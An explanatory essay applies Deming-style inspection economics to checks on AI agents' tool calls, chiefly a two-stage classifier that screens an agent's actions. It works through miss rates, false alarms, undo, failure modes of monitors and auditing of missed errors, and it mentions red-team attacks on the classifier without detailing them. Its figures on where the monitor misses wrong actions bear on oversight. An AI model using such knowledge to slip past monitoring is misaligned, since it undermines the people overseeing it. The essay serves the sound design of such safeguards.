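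Some checks cost a lot to build but almost nothing to run. *The Economics of Poka-Yoke Devices*, a page on Grout's website, gives Martin Starr's rule for such checks. A device is worth considering if its cost per day over the payback period is less than the daily output times the defect rate times the cost of a defect. The controller on Baudin's wafer furnace easily meets this test, since it paid for itself in about 18 days on average.

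### The same calculation for a tool call

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect and never rejects a good part. The first assumption matters in his bank example, where checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 was wrong. Under the rule, the bank should check every transaction, because the break-even error rate is one in 2,000. But Deming also says that a checker may find only half of such errors, or two-thirds at best. At one error in 1,000, a checker who finds half saves an average of 25 cents per check, which is what the check costs.

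A rule for agents therefore needs a few more quantities:

- *p* is the share of proposed actions that are wrong.
- *r* is the share of wrong actions that the check catches, or one minus the miss rate.
- *L* is the average loss if a wrong action runs.
- *c* is the cost of one check.
- *f* is the false-positive rate.
- *b* is the cost of blocking a good action.

Each check costs *c*. With probability *p* the action is wrong, and the check saves *L* if it catches it. With probability 1 − *p* the action is right, and the check wastes *b* if it blocks it. A check before the action pays when

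*p r L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) *f b*.

If the check is perfect, *r* is 1 and *f* is 0, and the formula becomes Deming's rule, *p* > *c*/*L*. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a short letter published long ago in an operations research journal, derives a rule for fallible checks from the penalty costs and the chance of detecting a failure.

The rates that Anthropic first published for auto mode give *r* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004. The cost *c* is close to zero for many users, because Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the classifier's computation. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is wrong and that blocking a good action costs $1. Both of these values are invented. The check breaks even when the average loss is

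*L* = (0.999 × 0.004 × $1) / (0.001 × 0.83) ≈ $4.80.

In 10,000 actions, about 10 are wrong, and the check stops about 8 of them. It also blocks about 40 good ones, which costs $40. The check saves more than it costs if a wrong action costs more than about $5 on average. Deleting a production database costs far more than that, but overwriting a scratch file may cost less.

The break-even loss depends heavily on the invented values:

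| Share of actions that are wrong | Break-even loss if a wrong block costs $1 | Break-even loss if a wrong block costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.48 | $9.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.80 | $96 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $48 | $964 |

A wrong block might cost $20 if the agent has to stop and wait for a person. Uncertainty about *r* matters much less. If *r* were actually 0.70, the break-even loss would rise only from $4.80 to $5.70.

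### How strict the check should be

The formula can also compare two versions of a check. With the same invented values, using only the first stage of auto mode's classifier would stop about one more wrong action in every 10,000 than using both stages, but it would also block about 810 more good ones. Using only the first stage is worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than about $780 on average. A company could reasonably use the first stage alone for production databases and both stages for everything else.

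*RESCUE (2026)*, a study of monitors for AI-controlled robots, derives the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is worth having. The monitor stops an attempt that seems to be failing, and the robot starts again. The break-even rate is the running cost saved by stopping real failures early, divided by the extra cost of a false alarm, which includes the wasted restart. Kang and colleagues' refusing gate may have been above its break-even rate when it lowered the scores of the strongest models.

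The loss *L* is the hardest quantity to estimate. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of letting a defect through is hard to quantify, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. A team can still rank losses without putting a dollar value on them. In its study of real sessions, Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

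The formula also relies on an average, so it treats a single loss of $1 million like a thousand losses of $1,000. A small company might survive the small losses but not the large one. For actions that could ruin a company, a check may be worth doing even when the formula doesn't justify it.

Since losses differ so much, one rule for all of an agent's actions wastes effort. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents (2026)* compares opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be. Both may be equally likely to go wrong, but the email needs a check much more. *CASEL (2026)* describes a controller that makes this choice for every call. It multiplies the estimated probability that the call is wrong by the estimated consequence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes into account whether anyone could reverse the action. It then weighs the remaining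 risk against the cost of computing and of interrupting the user, and chooses one of six responses:

- run the call
- verify it first
- try it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment
- ask the user to clarify
- ask for approval
- refuse

The controller can make bad decisions if its estimates are wrong. It also evaluates one step at a time, so it could miss steps that are harmless individually but harmful together.

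### What each safeguard changes

With a check in place, the expected cost of an action is

*c* + (1 − *p*) *f b* + *p* (1 − *r*) *L*.

The last term is the loss from wrong actions that get past the check. Checks before the action reduce it by raising *r*, undo and staging by lowering *L*, and informative inspection by lowering *p* for later actions.

Undo and checks can partly replace each other. If the average loss is $1,000, the check in the worked case prevents about $8,300 in losses per 10,000 actions and costs $40 in good actions blocked. If undo reduces the average loss to $50, the check prevents $415 in losses. At $3, it prevents less than the $40 it costs. Anthropic lets agents edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier because people can review and reverse those edits through version control.

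Feedback is most valuable where nothing stops errors beforehand. Suppose a log review finds the cause of half the wrong actions and the team removes it. At $1,000 per wrong action, that saves $5,000 per 10,000 actions if there is no check, but only about $850 if the check already stops 83 percent of them. Removing causes also makes the check less valuable, because it has fewer errors to catch but blocks just as many good actions, so halving *p* doubles the break-even loss.

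Feedback can also improve the check itself. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode, and used the successful attacks to decide what extra information the classifier needed. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier version had caught.

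A check partway through a long task can reduce the work lost to an error. If an agent makes a mistake somewhere in a ten-step task and the user looks only at the end, the agent redoes 5.5 steps on average. If the user also looks after step five, it redoes three. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) presents a model that chooses when to ask for confirmation by estimating the time a user would need to confirm, diagnose an error, correct it and have the work redone. In a study of 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, tasks took 13.5 percent less time with the model's intermediate checks than with confirmation only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The model minimises time, so it suits work that the agent can redo, and it is no reason to delay a check on a step that nobody can reverse.

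### How a team learns the numbers

A check can't count the wrong actions it misses. The team has to find those afterwards, so it also needs log review to estimate *r*. This takes a lot of reading when wrong actions are rare. Deming calculates that if one part in 5,000 is defective, a factory has to inspect 80,000 parts to find about 16 bad ones, and even then the estimate has a standard error of 25 percent. In the worked case, about 1.7 wrong actions per 10,000 get past the check, so the team would have to read about 94,000 actions to find 16 of them.

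A harness can narrow the search for missed wrong actions by recording the verdicts of both stages of a classifier like auto mode's. The full classifier missed 17 percent of wrong actions, but the first stage had flagged about 10 of those 17 percentage points before the second stage cleared them. A reviewer who read only the calls that the stages disagreed on would read about 8 percent of the log and find about 60 percent of the misses. The remaining misses are in the other 92 percent, so the reviewer would still need to sample those calls.

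Deming also describes how to decide whether a cheap test can replace a trusted one. The factory runs both tests on the same 200 items and counts the disagreements. Each bad item that the cheap test passes costs *k*₂, and each good item that it rejects costs the price of the item. A team could compare a small model with a careful engineer in the same way, but 200 ordinary tool calls would probably contain no errors, so the team would have to add known errors from the log.

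A team with no recorded errors still shouldn't assume that *p* is zero. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, which initially assumes that every error rate is equally likely. After *n* successes in a row, the estimated chance that the next attempt fails is 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, an agent that has run 98 migrations without a fault has a 1 percent chance of failing on the next. This is probably too pessimistic for a careful agent, but 98 successes are still weak evidence if a wrong migration would cost $100,000.

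### When the check itself breaks

In AHRQ's example, a device that fails 1 percent of the time cuts the harm from one cause a hundredfold, while a classifier that misses 17 percent cuts it only about sixfold. The hundredfold figure holds only if the device fails independently of the error and is out of order, on average, only 1 percent of the time. Whether it is out of order that rarely depends on how soon somebody notices that it has broken.

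Suppose a check breaks at random, about once in 1,000 days, and stays broken until someone tests it. It will be broken about 0.35 percent of the time if the team tests it weekly and about 16 percent if the team tests it once a year. To keep the figure at 1 percent, the team has to test it about every 20 days.

AHRQ borrows Reason's term latent error for a fault in a safety device that goes unnoticed until somebody needs the device. In 2002, a hospital regulator with a missing pin delivered nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, and two patients died. The fault went unnoticed for days while it harmed people. *Hospital To Pay Fine In 2 Deaths* (Dolan, 2002) reports that an assistant medical examiner recorded the first death as natural. Three days later, two other patients on the same equipment, who both survived, had low oxygen levels and slow heart rates, but staff didn't find out why. The next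 day, during the second fatal procedure, staff spent minutes trying to revive the patient with more of the same gas, believing it was oxygen, before they noticed the wrong connection.

Accounts differ on how the pin was lost. Dolan and AHRQ say it broke off, and the hospital's spokeswoman said investigators didn't suspect tampering. Morell (2002), in *Gas Delivery Mistakes Continue to Kill*, written months earlier, says somebody removed it. Morell also notes that staff often don't use oxygen analysers outside operating rooms. An analyser tests the gas itself, so it would probably have raised an alarm however the pin was lost. The pin was a check before the step, and the hospital also needed a quick check after it, because the first patient's oxygen level was the only sign that the pin was missing.

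The equivalent for an agent is to regularly send the harness a deliberately wrong call, aimed at a dummy target, and see whether the check stops it. Without this test, a week with no blocked actions could mean either that the agent made no errors or that the check has crashed.

AHRQ recommends devices that fail safely. The air brakes on a truck engage if the air pressure drops, and a regulator that needed pressure on its pins to open the gas flow would have delivered nothing once a pin was missing. We can use the cost formula to decide when an agent's checks should fail this way. A broken check can't tell good actions from bad, so the harness can only stop everything or let everything through. Stopping everything costs (1 − *p*)*b* per action, and letting everything through costs *pL*. With *p* = 0.001 and *b* = $1, stopping is cheaper only when the average loss is more than $999. So it's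 reasonable to carry on without the check for a while for ordinary file edits, but not for deletions in production. People are also more likely to notice and repair a broken check if it stops everything.

People may change their behaviour because a check exists. AHRQ cites the psychologist Gerald Wilde, who argued that anti-lock brakes hadn't reduced accidents because drivers with them drove faster in bad weather. An engineer who trusts the classifier might give an agent vaguer instructions or wider access, which raises *p*. A check that catches 83 percent of wrong actions would still do more good than harm unless *p* rose about sixfold.

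### False alarms when every action is checked

In the worked case, the check blocks about 48 actions in 10,000, and 40 of those are good. Because five out of six blocked actions are harmless, a person reviewing them would probably start to approve them by habit.

Long tasks make this worse. If a task has 200 tool calls and the check wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of good ones, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 55 percent. If each block ended the task, most long tasks would fail. Letting the agent try another way, as auto mode does, keeps *b* low, which makes it practical to check every action.

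Errors also accumulate over a long task, which is a reason to keep the check despite its false alarms. Deming gives the example of a car's trunk with 70 welded joints. A welder who fails on one joint in 2,100 produces a leak in one trunk in 30. An agent that makes one wrong call in 1,000 has an 18 percent chance of making at least one in a task of 200 calls.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how clearly the check reports the reason for it. AHRQ describes the Metal Molder, a 1997 toy for casting small charms from molten metal. It had so many safety locks that when it stopped, children couldn't work out which lock was responsible or how to restart it. An agent has the same problem when a harness has ten checks that all return "permission denied", and it may try the wrong fix many times. If the error message identifies the condition that failed, such as a live database called "production"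 when the task named "staging", the agent or the engineer can correct it at once.

Managers can also easily overlook prevented losses when they decide what to pay for. "No One Ever Gets Credit For Fixing Problems That Never Happened" by Repenning and Sterman, which AHRQ cites, explains why managers tend to favour immediate production over prevention. A team that judges its checks only by complaints will hear about the 40 good actions they blocked but not the 8 bad ones they stopped, so it needs to count both.
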